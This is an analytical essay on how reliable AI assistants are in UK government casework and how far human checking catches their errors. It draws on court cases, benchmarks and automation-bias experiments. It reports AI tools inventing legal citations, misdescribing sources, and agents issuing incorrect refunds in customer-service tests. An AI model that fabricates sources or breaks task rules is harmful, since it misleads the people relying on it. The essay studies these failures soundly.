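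A complete list of such judgments would still not give an error rate. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and he acknowledges that filings must contain more fake citations than he lists. Nobody knows how many filings people used AI to prepare, so there is no total to divide the count by. The count can also fall while errors rise. If courts notice half of 100 errors one year and a quarter of 150 the next, the count drops from 50 to about 38.

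In the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), people without a lawyer were responsible in 64% of the entries, and lawyers or law firms in 18%. Lee warns that this doesn't show which group makes more mistakes. His list also includes suspected and disputed cases, so some of the errors may have had nothing to do with AI.

The people who found these errors were outside the organisations that made them, and had the knowledge or the motive to look. The Dutch police knew what had happened in Amsterdam, the Australian academic knew the literature, and the boy's lawyers wanted to win. A taxpayer who gets a wrong letter from HMRC and has no adviser often lacks both the knowledge and the motive, and will probably pay.

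Successful checks are just as hard to see. When a caseworker deletes a false deadline from a draft, no judge writes about it, and nobody reports the thousands of drafts that were already correct. Concluding from the published cases alone that human review never works would be as unfounded as concluding from HMRC's clean record that it always does.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Most of the errors in these cases were of the easiest kind to catch, because a checker can find out whether a match, a book or a judgment exists without understanding the argument it supports. At two minutes a search, checking Harber's nine decisions would have taken 18 minutes. Software can do much of this work, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. Invented citations should therefore be among the first errors to disappear, even if people become no more careful.

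A wrong description of a real source takes longer to catch than an invented source, because somebody has to read the source. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes an American lawyer who learned that quotations in his court filing did not exist. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. His firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. The court made him pay $2,500 personally and did not penalise the firm.

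Courts seem to catch few filings whose only error is misdescribing a real case. Of the 50 most recent decisions in Charlotin's database in early May 2026, 42 involved something fabricated, and only one involved a misdescribed real case and nothing else. AI tools may seldom misdescribe real cases, but it is at least as likely that opponents and judges stop checking once they find a nonexistent case, or confirm that a case exists without reading it.

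Some output has to be checked against a whole body of evidence. A police officer in England uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Copilot and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement, one that would achieve the highest sentence. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, and the force removed the officer from frontline duty. The offender's application to challenge his sentence failed. Checking whether such a statement exaggerates what the mother said would require going through the interviews or asking her.

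The summaries that HMRC staff produce with Copilot are more like that statement than a list of citations. Suppose a caseworker asks for a one-page summary of a 120-page file. At two minutes a page, a full check takes four hours, about as long as reading the file without a summary. She can save time only by doing a partial check, and the summary doesn't show which pages she needs to read.

Each statement in the summary links to its source, so she can check more quickly whether the taxpayer really wrote what the summary attributes to him. The links cover only what Copilot included. If it left out one of his letters, she has no link to click, and the summary still reads as if it were complete.

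## How reliable must an assistant be before its output can go unchecked?

Whether a caseworker should leave part of a summary unchecked to save time depends on how often such summaries are wrong, how likely she is to find an error by checking, and how much harm an error would do. An assistant that drafts penalty decisions may need checking even if it is right 99% of the time, but 80% accuracy may be enough for suggesting meeting titles.

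### What a 90% accuracy score covers

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot that answers the public's questions using guidance on the government's website. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), its accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90% in the latest, thanks to the team's work and better AI models.

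Subject experts and automated tools marked the answers, which makes this much stronger evidence than the surveys in the Copilot trials. They counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many answers failed because they covered only part of the question, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that one answer in ten was false.

However, the chatbot gives no answer to 12% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the answers it gives, about 79% of in-scope questions (0.88 × 0.90) get an accurate answer. Readers need both figures, but it makes sense to report them separately because giving no answer is usually safer than giving a wrong one.

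The 90% is also an average across all topics. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which speaks for taxpayers who can't afford professional advice, tried the chatbot on common tax questions and described three of the answers in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot dealt well with a question about whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return. Its answer that no capital gains tax would arise on a house given to a sister was wrong. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due. The third answer, that someone with a pension of £33,000 need not repay their winter fuel payment, holds only if other income doesn't take them over £35,000, though further down it did suggest checking the threshold.

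LITRG's test suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%, but LITRG gave no figure and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller. In a test of ten questions, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would get two or more wrong about one time in four. Both results could also be correct. If a tenth of all questions are about tax and the chatbot gets 70% of those right, it would average 90% overall by getting 92% of the rest right. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out that the chatbot doesn't draw on HMRC's detailed manuals, which is some reason to expect it to be weaker on tax.

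### Running the same task again

An assistant can also answer the same request well one time and badly the next, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on open-ended research questions and simulated airline customer service, and ran each task five times.

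The formula (2p − 1)² scores how consistent an agent's results are on a task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose two agents are each right 60% of the time on 100 tasks. One gets the same 60 tasks right on every run, so its consistency is 1. The other gets every task right three times in five, so its consistency is 0.04. An employer could learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but the second is equally likely to fail on any task.

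Rabanser and colleagues scored overall reliability by combining consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness is how well an agent copes with technical faults and reworded instructions, and predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its success. They found that accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months, while reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on the research questions. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on the research questions they were not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and some were worse. A worker therefore can't rely on an agent's stated confidence to pick out the answers that need checking.

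How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how reliability is scored. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, run by Rabanser and colleagues, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but there is no known way to convert points on one scale into points on the other. More accurate agents tend to be more reliable. The team acknowledges that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but says that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

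Some later results are more encouraging. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which tested models on finding the root causes of faults, ran each case three times. A weaker model got 32–36% of cases right on some runs and wrong on others, compared with 7–8% for a stronger model. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), two leading models extracted information from component datasheets and got all 25 test items right in every repeat.

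Even the best models are inconsistent on difficult work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 100 programming tasks chosen to be hard for them, five times each. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap that could be due to chance. Opus 5.5 produced a perfect solution at least once on 47 tasks, but did so all five times on only 9. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 36 and 15. Opus 5.5 would suit a team that can test several attempts and keep the best, while GPT-6 Astra would suit one that will use the first attempt.

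Across repeated runs, a third model, Claude Fable 5.1, varied the most of the seven on individual tasks, but its average was the most stable because the ups and downs cancelled out. An employer that repeated a test and got the same average could wrongly conclude that staff would get the same answers each time.

Assistants also become less reliable as tasks get longer, though the effect is smaller in office work than in programming. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-source models on tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. In programming, the average share of each task completed correctly fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest. In document processing, which is closer to what HMRC's staff do, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The small drop is reassuring about long files, but 0.74 is a poor score for tasks that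 would take a person under five minutes.

### After an update

GOV.UK Chat became more accurate partly because its developers moved to better models, and they built it so that they can keep upgrading. But a newer model isn't always better at a particular job. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested how well models find defects in written requirements for engineering projects, scoring them from 0 to 1 and penalising both missed defects and false alarms. GPT-5 scored 0.43, while its successors GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.31, 0.37 and 0.30.

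An assistant's performance can also change without any announcement. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) made 30 mechanics problems impossible by altering a value or an assumption in each. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible versions in three runs. In a new round that began about a day later, with the same prompts and model name, it rejected 12. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model behind the name had changed or whether its behaviour varies more than the first three runs had shown.

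Opus 5 still solved 28 of the 30 sound versions, against 29 before, so an employer that tested it only on sound questions would have noticed nothing. This matters for casework, where files have contradictory dates and missing pages that an assistant should point out instead of working around. Yang and Wang advise testing again whenever the model, the service or the format of the answers changes.

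### How many checks a claim of reliability needs

An employer that wants to know an assistant's error rate has to check a sample of its output. Finding no errors in the sample only puts an upper limit on the rate. If the true error rate is e and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − e)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any error rate that would make this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives a 95% upper bound of approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

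| Checks, all without errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an assistant's output passes 300 checks without a failure, that supports a claim that its failure rate is below 1%, but nothing stronger. Engineers have long used this method, called zero-failure testing, to certify products that are expensive to test, according to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024). *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 test cases for a system that turns written descriptions into formal design models, and claims only that the failure rate is below about 0.5%.

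The perfect scores on datasheets look less impressive by this standard. With 25 items, the upper bound on the error rate is 12%, and repeating the same 25 doesn't lower it, because repeats only test whether the model is consistent. The Government Digital Service reported that its safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into giving inappropriate answers. That result is compatible with up to 0.6% of attacks succeeding, and this limit applies only if future attackers try the same sort of thing.

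Finding even one error sharply raises the number of checks an employer needs to claim an error rate "below 1%", to about 475, and finding two raises it to about 630. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports a similarly large increase for road tests of self-driving cars. Estimating an error rate takes even more work. Measuring a rate of around 2% to within one percentage point takes about 770 checks, by a formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026).

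These numbers hold only if the employer picks the outputs to check at random, from one kind of task and one version of the tool, and the checker finds every error. If the checker finds only 70% of errors, 300 checks are equivalent to 210 perfect ones, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to 1.4%.

### Why everyday use doesn't count as checking

A caseworker who has used 300 of Copilot's drafts without noticing a problem may have tested it less thoroughly than she thinks. If she read them only for sense, she might notice only one in ten errors. Reading 300 drafts this way is equivalent to 30 proper checks, so the error rate could be as high as 10%.

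Most users have seen far fewer than 300 outputs. At the rate of 1.14 actions per working day in the trade department's pilot, a user sees about 23 outputs in a month of 20 working days. If 5% of outputs are wrong, almost a third of such users will see no errors in a month, however carefully they read. They will have good reason, from their own experience, to tell colleagues that the tool is fine.

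The drafts people check aren't a random sample either. People look up dates that seem odd, so the errors they miss are mostly plausible ones. The Department for Business and Trade reported that 43% of those who filled in a diary in the same pilot said they had seen no false or misleading information presented as fact, though some of them may have missed it.

### When a check is worth its cost

With an estimate of the error rate, an employer can work out which outputs to check. Let e be the error rate, d the chance that a check finds an error, L the loss if an error gets through, and c the cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss is e × L. With one, it is e × (1 − d) × L, plus the cost c. Checking is worthwhile when it saves more than it costs, which is when

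e × d × L > c.

In an example with invented figures, 2% of an assistant's outputs are wrong, and a check finds 70% of errors. Each check takes six minutes, which costs £3 at £30 an hour. If an error would cost £50, a check saves 0.02 × 0.7 × £50 = £0.70 on average, so it isn't worth £3. If an error would cost £500, a check saves £7 on average and is worth doing. Checking is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about £214.

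By the same rule, an output can go unchecked when its error rate is below c / (d × L). An employer can claim to have reached that rate only after n thorough checks find no errors, with n large enough to bring the 3/n bound down to that rate.

| Loss from an error | Average saving from one check if e = 2% | Check at £3? | Leave unchecked if the error rate is below | Clean checks needed to show this |
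|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £0.70 | No | 8.6% | 35 |
| £500 | £7 | Yes | 0.86% | 350 |
| £5,000 | £70 | Yes | 0.086% | 3,500 |

How reliable an assistant must be before checking can stop therefore depends on the task. For notes and routine emails, an afternoon of testing may be enough. For decisions that could cost someone £5,000, few teams will ever collect enough evidence to stop, so most should keep checking.

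The loss has to include what the taxpayer loses. If HMRC counted only its own costs, a wrong penalty that the taxpayer paid without complaint would look like no loss. The error rate should be specific to the output being considered, so a worker with a specific reason to doubt a draft should use a higher rate than the average. Checks also needn't cover a whole document. Looking up the deadline in a letter might cost 50p and prevent most of the serious harm.

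The rule ignores the losses that occur when checkers sometimes change right answers to wrong ones. These losses can make a check by someone who doesn't know the subject worse than no check. In the £500 case, a check brings a net gain of £4. If the checker also spoiled 1% of the correct outputs, at £500 each, the expected loss would be £4.90 per output, slightly more than the gain.

### From one worker to 28,000

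If HMRC's 28,000 licence holders each took 1.14 actions per working day, they would take about 32,000 actions a day, and at an error rate of 2% about 640 of those would go wrong. Only the number of licences comes from HMRC. The usage rate comes from another department in late 2024 and is probably too low by now. The error rate is invented, and the calculation treats each action as one output that is either right or wrong.

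Checking every output at £3 each would cost about £96,000 a day and catch about 450 of the 640 errors. If each error cost £50, the checks would prevent losses of only £22,000 a day. If each cost £500, they would prevent £223,000. Real work includes both kinds. If an error would cost £500 in a tenth of the outputs and £50 in the rest, checking only that tenth costs about £9,600 a day and prevents losses of £22,000. It also lets through about 575 of the £50 errors every day. HMRC might find that hard to defend in public, even though preventing those errors would cost more than it saved.

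Agents change the calculation because their output can take effect before anyone sees it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a 90% success rate can be good enough for an assistant, but that nobody should accept the same rate from a system working alone if its failures are unpredictable. Under the decision rule, letting an agent act alone means deciding in advance never to check its work. That can be right for filing documents, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, but wrong for issuing refunds.

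### What too little reliance costs

It is easy to overlook the time HMRC caseworkers waste rewriting drafts that were already right. A taxpayer may complain about a wrong letter, but nobody complains that a caseworker spent half an hour on an unnecessary rewrite. If each of 28,000 users rejected one good output a week that would have saved ten minutes, they would lose about 4,700 hours a week, the working time of some 126 full-time staff. Taxpayers would also wait longer for replies.

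Rejecting an assistant can also lead to more errors. In the trade department's pilot, evaluators watched people summarise reports and marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Summaries made with Copilot averaged 4 out of 5 for accuracy and took under 13 minutes, compared with 2.5 and nearly 42 minutes for those made without it. Only 11 people took part in the observed tasks, so this is weak evidence, and Copilot users did worse on spreadsheets. But if the result holds for summaries, banning Copilot for them would make a department's work slower and less accurate. One user in the pilot said they were "more hesitant to use it than I should have been" because they worried that information might be sensitive.

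The argument for using an assistant that makes mistakes is that it may make fewer than staff do on their own. If caseworkers get 5% of letters wrong and the assistant gets 2% wrong, then over 10,000 letters the caseworkers make 500 errors and the assistant makes 200. Rejecting the assistant because it makes mistakes would therefore lead to 300 more errors. If a caseworker also checks each draft and catches 70% of the assistant's errors, 60 remain.

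This is a good argument, and listing the assistant's mistakes isn't enough to answer it. People often forgive a colleague's mistake more readily than a machine's, but a wrong bill harms a taxpayer just as much when a person wrote it. However, the argument assumes that the assistant's errors and people's errors are equally harmful and distributed in the same way.

### Rare, severe and shared errors

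An assistant can make fewer errors than a person and still do more damage. In the example above, suppose each caseworker error costs £50, an average of £2.50 per letter. Suppose the assistant's errors also cost £50 each, except that one letter in 1,000 contains an error that costs £10,000. The assistant's errors then cost an average of £10.95 per letter, over four times as much as the caseworkers', even though it makes fewer than half as many.

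A test of ordinary size would probably miss rare, severe errors. If one letter in 1,000 contains a severe error, there is a 74% chance that 300 randomly chosen letters contain none. An employer could look for such errors by testing the assistant on cases with large sums or vulnerable taxpayers, but the employer would have to guess where the errors might occur.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common pattern among agents in which most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a high average. In their customer-service tests, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. However, the most common violations were incorrect refunds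 and charges, which would concern a tax authority.

Errors that share a cause are a different problem. When many caseworkers rely on memory, they tend to make different mistakes, and a colleague may correct one of them. If Copilot's search starts returning an outdated page of guidance, everyone who asks about that rule may get the same wrong answer. Checks are most needed in this situation, but a caseworker who checks the answer against the same page will confirm it, so d falls to zero.

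Shared errors also undermine the 3/n bound, which assumes that errors are independent. If HMRC sent 10,000 letters of one type every week, and one week in fifty a fault put the wrong deadline in all of them, the long-run error rate would be 2%. But a team that checked 300 letters in a normal week would find no errors and report a rate below 1%.

The same 300 checks would work much better spread over fifty weeks, at six a week. In the week of the fault, all six letters would be wrong, and anyone who checked them against current guidance would see it at once. HMRC could then trace and correct every letter from that week, which it can't do with 200 unrelated mistakes scattered through a year's post.

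## Why do people stop checking a tool that is usually right?

The calculations so far have treated the chance that a check finds an error as a fixed number, such as 70%. In practice it depends on who is checking, what else they have to do and what they expect to find. A caseworker who has just caught a false deadline will probably read the next draft closely, but after fifty sound drafts she may only skim. Psychologists were studying this problem decades before chatbots existed, mostly in simulated cockpits, and found several causes. It is less certain how far these causes apply to someone reading a letter that Copilot drafted.

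### Complacency

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants were supposed to catch. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

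After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently with either kind of routine, so they were clearly capable of the work. But people who also had to steer an aircraft and manage fuel seem to have stopped looking at the part of the screen that appeared to need no attention.

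Office work is more like the version of the experiment with several tasks, since HMRC staff have other work besides reading Copilot's drafts. A test in which staff only look for errors will therefore overstate how well they find them on a normal day. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether people relax as a tool gets better, because Parasuraman and his colleagues compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and the steady group included people whose automated routine was consistently poor.

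### Automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

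An error of omission means missing a problem because the aid did not announce it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. An error of commission means following a wrong instruction without verifying it, or despite evidence against it. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct information was on the screen every time.

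These students underestimated the aid but still followed it when it was wrong. It announced 94% of events and 94% of its instructions were correct, but on average they estimated both figures at about 81%. Those who felt that it had taken responsibility off them tended to make more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. They were asked about this feeling afterwards, though, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

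Both kinds of error can happen in casework. If Copilot's summary leaves out the letter about a taxpayer's stay in hospital, a caseworker who relies on the summary makes an error of omission. If she sends a draft with a wrong deadline, she makes an error of commission. The students could have avoided either error by glancing at a gauge, but the caseworker may have to open the file and read it. She does know tax, though, while the students had only just learned their task.

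The aid also improved students' overall accuracy, from an average of 83.68 correct responses out of 100 events without it to 88.67 with it. Removing it would have prevented the errors it caused, but students would have made a larger number of errors on their own. The aid was worth having unless the events it got wrong mattered much more than the rest.

### Errors that hardly ever come up

People also often miss things that rarely appear. In "Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches" (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. People who keep finding nothing stop searching each picture sooner.

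Some of the misses may have happened because people pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last response, which suggests that volunteers had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "no" and noticed the target a moment too late. A caseworker who approves drafts all day could fall into the same rhythm, but she can't take back a letter once she has sent it.

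If 2% of an assistant's drafts contain an error, the person reading them is looking for something rare. Wolfe's volunteers searched pictures for tools and knew what a tool looks like, but an error in a letter could be a wrong date, a missing exception or a sentence that is true of someone else. Rare errors are therefore probably even harder to find in letters, though the experiment didn't test this.

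### Does a better tool get less effort?

Checking takes effort, and the better the tool, the less a worker gains by checking. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this mathematically. A worker sees a recommendation and estimates how likely it is to be wrong. She can accept it or examine the case herself, which takes effort C and, in the model, always gives her the right answer. If a right answer is worth 1 to her, she examines the case only when the chance that the recommendation is wrong is greater than C.

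Suppose C is 0.1 and a tool has a 20% chance of being wrong on each case. The worker checks every case and makes no mistakes. Her employer then buys a better tool that is wrong only 5% of the time. She stops checking, and 5% of her decisions are wrong. Her decisions got worse because the tool improved, although she behaved sensibly by her own standards throughout.

This is close to the rule that a check is worthwhile when e × d × L > c, which also implies less checking as errors become rarer. So some of what looks like laziness is a reasonable response to a good tool. But the caseworker has less at stake than the taxpayer, because the caseworker only spends six minutes on the check, while the taxpayer pays the penalty if it is wrong. The model also assumes, too generously, that people's checks never fail. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that with fallible workers, accuracy would fall as the tool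 improved and then rise above its starting level.

He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each read 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew which decisions were right. He randomly assigned recruiters to receive either no AI recommendations or recommendations from a tool that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or perfect. Those with a tool knew how accurate it was and could get used to it on practice applications. The results cover the last 32 applications read by each of the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

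| Tool | Followed its advice | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% is far too small to show that a better tool leads to worse decisions (p = 0.52), although the experiment is often cited as proof of this. Recruiters with the worse tool did better on a second measure, which also accounted for how confident they were, but that result was only borderline significant.

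The effect on time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no tool, while those with the 75% tool took ten seconds longer. A visibly flawed tool seems to have made people look harder, rather than a good one making them careless, so "falling asleep" is an odd name for the effect.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters using an 85% accurate tool would have done better if they had always followed its recommendations. He also doubts that accuracy caused the differences between the groups. Dell'Acqua's instructions said the better tool performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the worse one "well" with "some" mistakes, so recruiters may have reacted to the wording. Collins suspects that repeating the experiment would not reproduce the difference in decisions.

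Because each decision was a yes or a no, the averages in the table allow a rough estimate of how often recruiters made each kind of mistake. With the 85% tool, they accepted wrong advice on about 7 applications in 100 and rejected correct advice on about 18, so under-reliance caused more than twice as many mistakes as over-reliance. Experienced recruiters overruled the perfect tool more often than less experienced ones did, so it improved their accuracy by only 10.9 percentage points, compared with 16.8 for the less experienced group.

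### Do people check what a chatbot writes?

A language model produces an argument in full sentences, whereas the cockpit aids issued alarms and Dell'Acqua's tools issued recommendations. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning questions where the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Some worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions that made it right on some questions and wrong on others.

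People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the output with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one defined step and keeps control of the rest. People who trusted AI more surrendered more often, as did people who get less enjoyment from thinking.

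Press reports differ on how often people accepted the wrong answers. Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that they accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* gives 80%, perhaps because it refers to one of the three experiments. Both figures overstate the harm, since some of these people would have got the question wrong without the chatbot. The fall of 15 points is a better measure of the harm.

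Those results also support using chatbots. If people gain 25 points when the chatbot is right and lose 15 when it is wrong, whatever its overall accuracy, then it helps on average as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time. At 95% accuracy, the average gain is 23 points. "Surrender" to a tool like that may be an efficient choice, particularly on puzzles with no consequences.

The chatbot in the experiments was wrong often enough to give people reason to doubt it, and many accepted its errors anyway. These results don't establish that people stop checking because a tool is usually right. Some workers may check little from the start, rather than become complacent over time.

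In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people working with a chatbot. The participants ranked items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 errors for the summary and 20 for the trip, and instructed the chatbot to defend them if anyone asked. They scored over-reliance on those two tasks by counting the planted errors in each person's final answer.

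In the trip-planning task, people who over-relied heavily copied and pasted five or six times in a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing the text. Those who over-relied least pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. They also tended to read the task before consulting the chatbot, and one said they had "a rough outline in my mind" by then. On the ranking task, those who over-relied heavily went back to the chatbot for one item after another, while the others read its answer and then did the ranking themselves.

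A smaller group hesitated for a long time, asked the chatbot a question and then accepted its answer. They had noticed that something might be wrong, but they relied on the chatbot that had made the error to check it. A caseworker does the same thing when they ask Copilot whether a deadline it gave them is correct.

The link between pasting and over-reliance is partly an artifact of the method. Anyone who pastes a paragraph with a planted error has that error in their answer unless they remove it, and someone who writes a very short summary will include fewer errors whether or not they checked. Reading the task first is stronger evidence, because the scoring doesn't directly reward it. But careful people may both read first and catch more errors, in which case telling everyone to read first would help less than the pattern suggests.

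### Good prose, deadlines and the employer's approval

Copilot's drafts are equally polished whether or not it found the right guidance, but readers are used to taking good prose as a sign of care. A finished letter also gives them little reason to stop and check, because a false date doesn't stand out the way a gauge in the red zone does. Blanchard and colleagues note in a research review that people trying to get something done seldom ask whether what they are told is true unless something prompts them. In one study they describe, adding explanations to a chatbot's answers made the answers seem better and led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on wrong answers.

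Time pressure makes it harder to check a tool's answers. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, it lowered people's scores. Correct chatbot answers made up some of the loss, while wrong ones lowered accuracy with or without time pressure. Their third experiment paid people for each correct answer and gave them immediate feedback, which improved performance but did not stop them from following wrong answers. So neither haste nor a lack of motivation fully explains why people follow wrong answers. Haste must still matter in an office with a backlog, though, since a worker who has two minutes for a letter can't do a six-minute check, however vigilant she is.

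An employer's endorsement may also be a reason people stop checking. If HMRC buys an assistant, puts it inside Word and Outlook, and trains staff to use it, staff can reasonably infer that somebody has made sure it works, as they normally would with office equipment. But caseworkers may be relying on the department's testing while the department relies on their judgement.

There is little direct evidence that endorsement reduces checking. Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of assistants that an organisation provides in its own name, and describe the effect of a branded interface as understudied. Liu and colleagues unintentionally came close to testing endorsement. They told participants to use the chatbot and to take the experiment seriously or risk losing some of their pay, and they set the time limits so that people would need its help. Those conditions would be familiar to many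 office workers, but every participant worked under them, so their effect on checking cannot be isolated.

### What workers say about their own checking

In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research published *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Respondents described 936 tasks they had done with it and said they had thought critically in about 59% of them. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI tool, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. For most tasks, they said thinking took less effort than it would have without AI. One person in sales said that having to meet a daily quota left little time to think about the results.

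The survey results fit the idea that trust in a tool reduces checking, and unlike the laboratory studies, they come from real workers describing real tasks. But the survey can't establish the cause. People may have confidence in AI mainly on easy tasks, which need less critical thought anyway. Less effort can also be a benefit on tasks that shouldn't require hard thought, such as laying out an agenda.

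A larger problem is that the survey measured what people believe about their own thinking. Skitka's students gave a sceptical estimate of their aid but still followed its wrong instructions, and Shaw and Nave's participants felt more confident after using a chatbot that was wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe another experiment in which people who searched with a language model were more satisfied than those who used ordinary search, even when their choices were less accurate.

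HMRC therefore can't find out by asking its staff whether they still check Copilot's drafts. Computer logs would be better evidence, since they could record whether anyone opened a cited document or changed the text before sending it. But a person can open a document without reading it, or leave a draft unchanged because it was right.

### Can a better assistant let more errors through?

Suppose an assistant gets 10% of letters wrong and caseworkers catch 80% of its errors. An update then cuts the error rate to 3%. Caseworkers now see so few errors that they read less closely and catch only 30% of them. The share of letters with an undetected error rises from 0.10 × 0.20 = 2.0% to 0.03 × 0.70 = 2.1%.

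| Out of 10,000 letters | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 1,000 | 300 |
| Errors caught | 800 | 90 |
| Errors sent to taxpayers | 200 | 210 |

The assistant makes 70% fewer errors, but taxpayers receive ten more than before because caseworkers catch a smaller share of them. If caseworkers had kept catching 80% of errors, only 60 would have reached taxpayers. A manager who counted corrections would see them fall from 800 to 90 and might well report that the letters had improved enormously. HMRC would still gain something, because caseworkers would spend less time checking and correcting.

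These figures are all invented, and the result depends on a very large fall in detection. The update fails to help taxpayers only if the share of errors caught drops to a third or below, since 0.03 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.02, or 2%.

Wolfe's experiment is the most direct test of what happens as errors become rarer, and it doesn't support such a large fall. When the share of pictures containing a tool dropped from 10% to 1%, people found 70% of the tools instead of 84%. The share of all pictures with a missed tool still fell, from 1.6% to 0.3%, because there were so many fewer tools to miss.

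Skitka's students noticed 97% of the six events without an aid, but about 59% with one. Because that experiment compared having an aid with having none, it doesn't show what would happen if the aid improved. Parasuraman's experiment doesn't show this either, because it compared steady with changing reliability.

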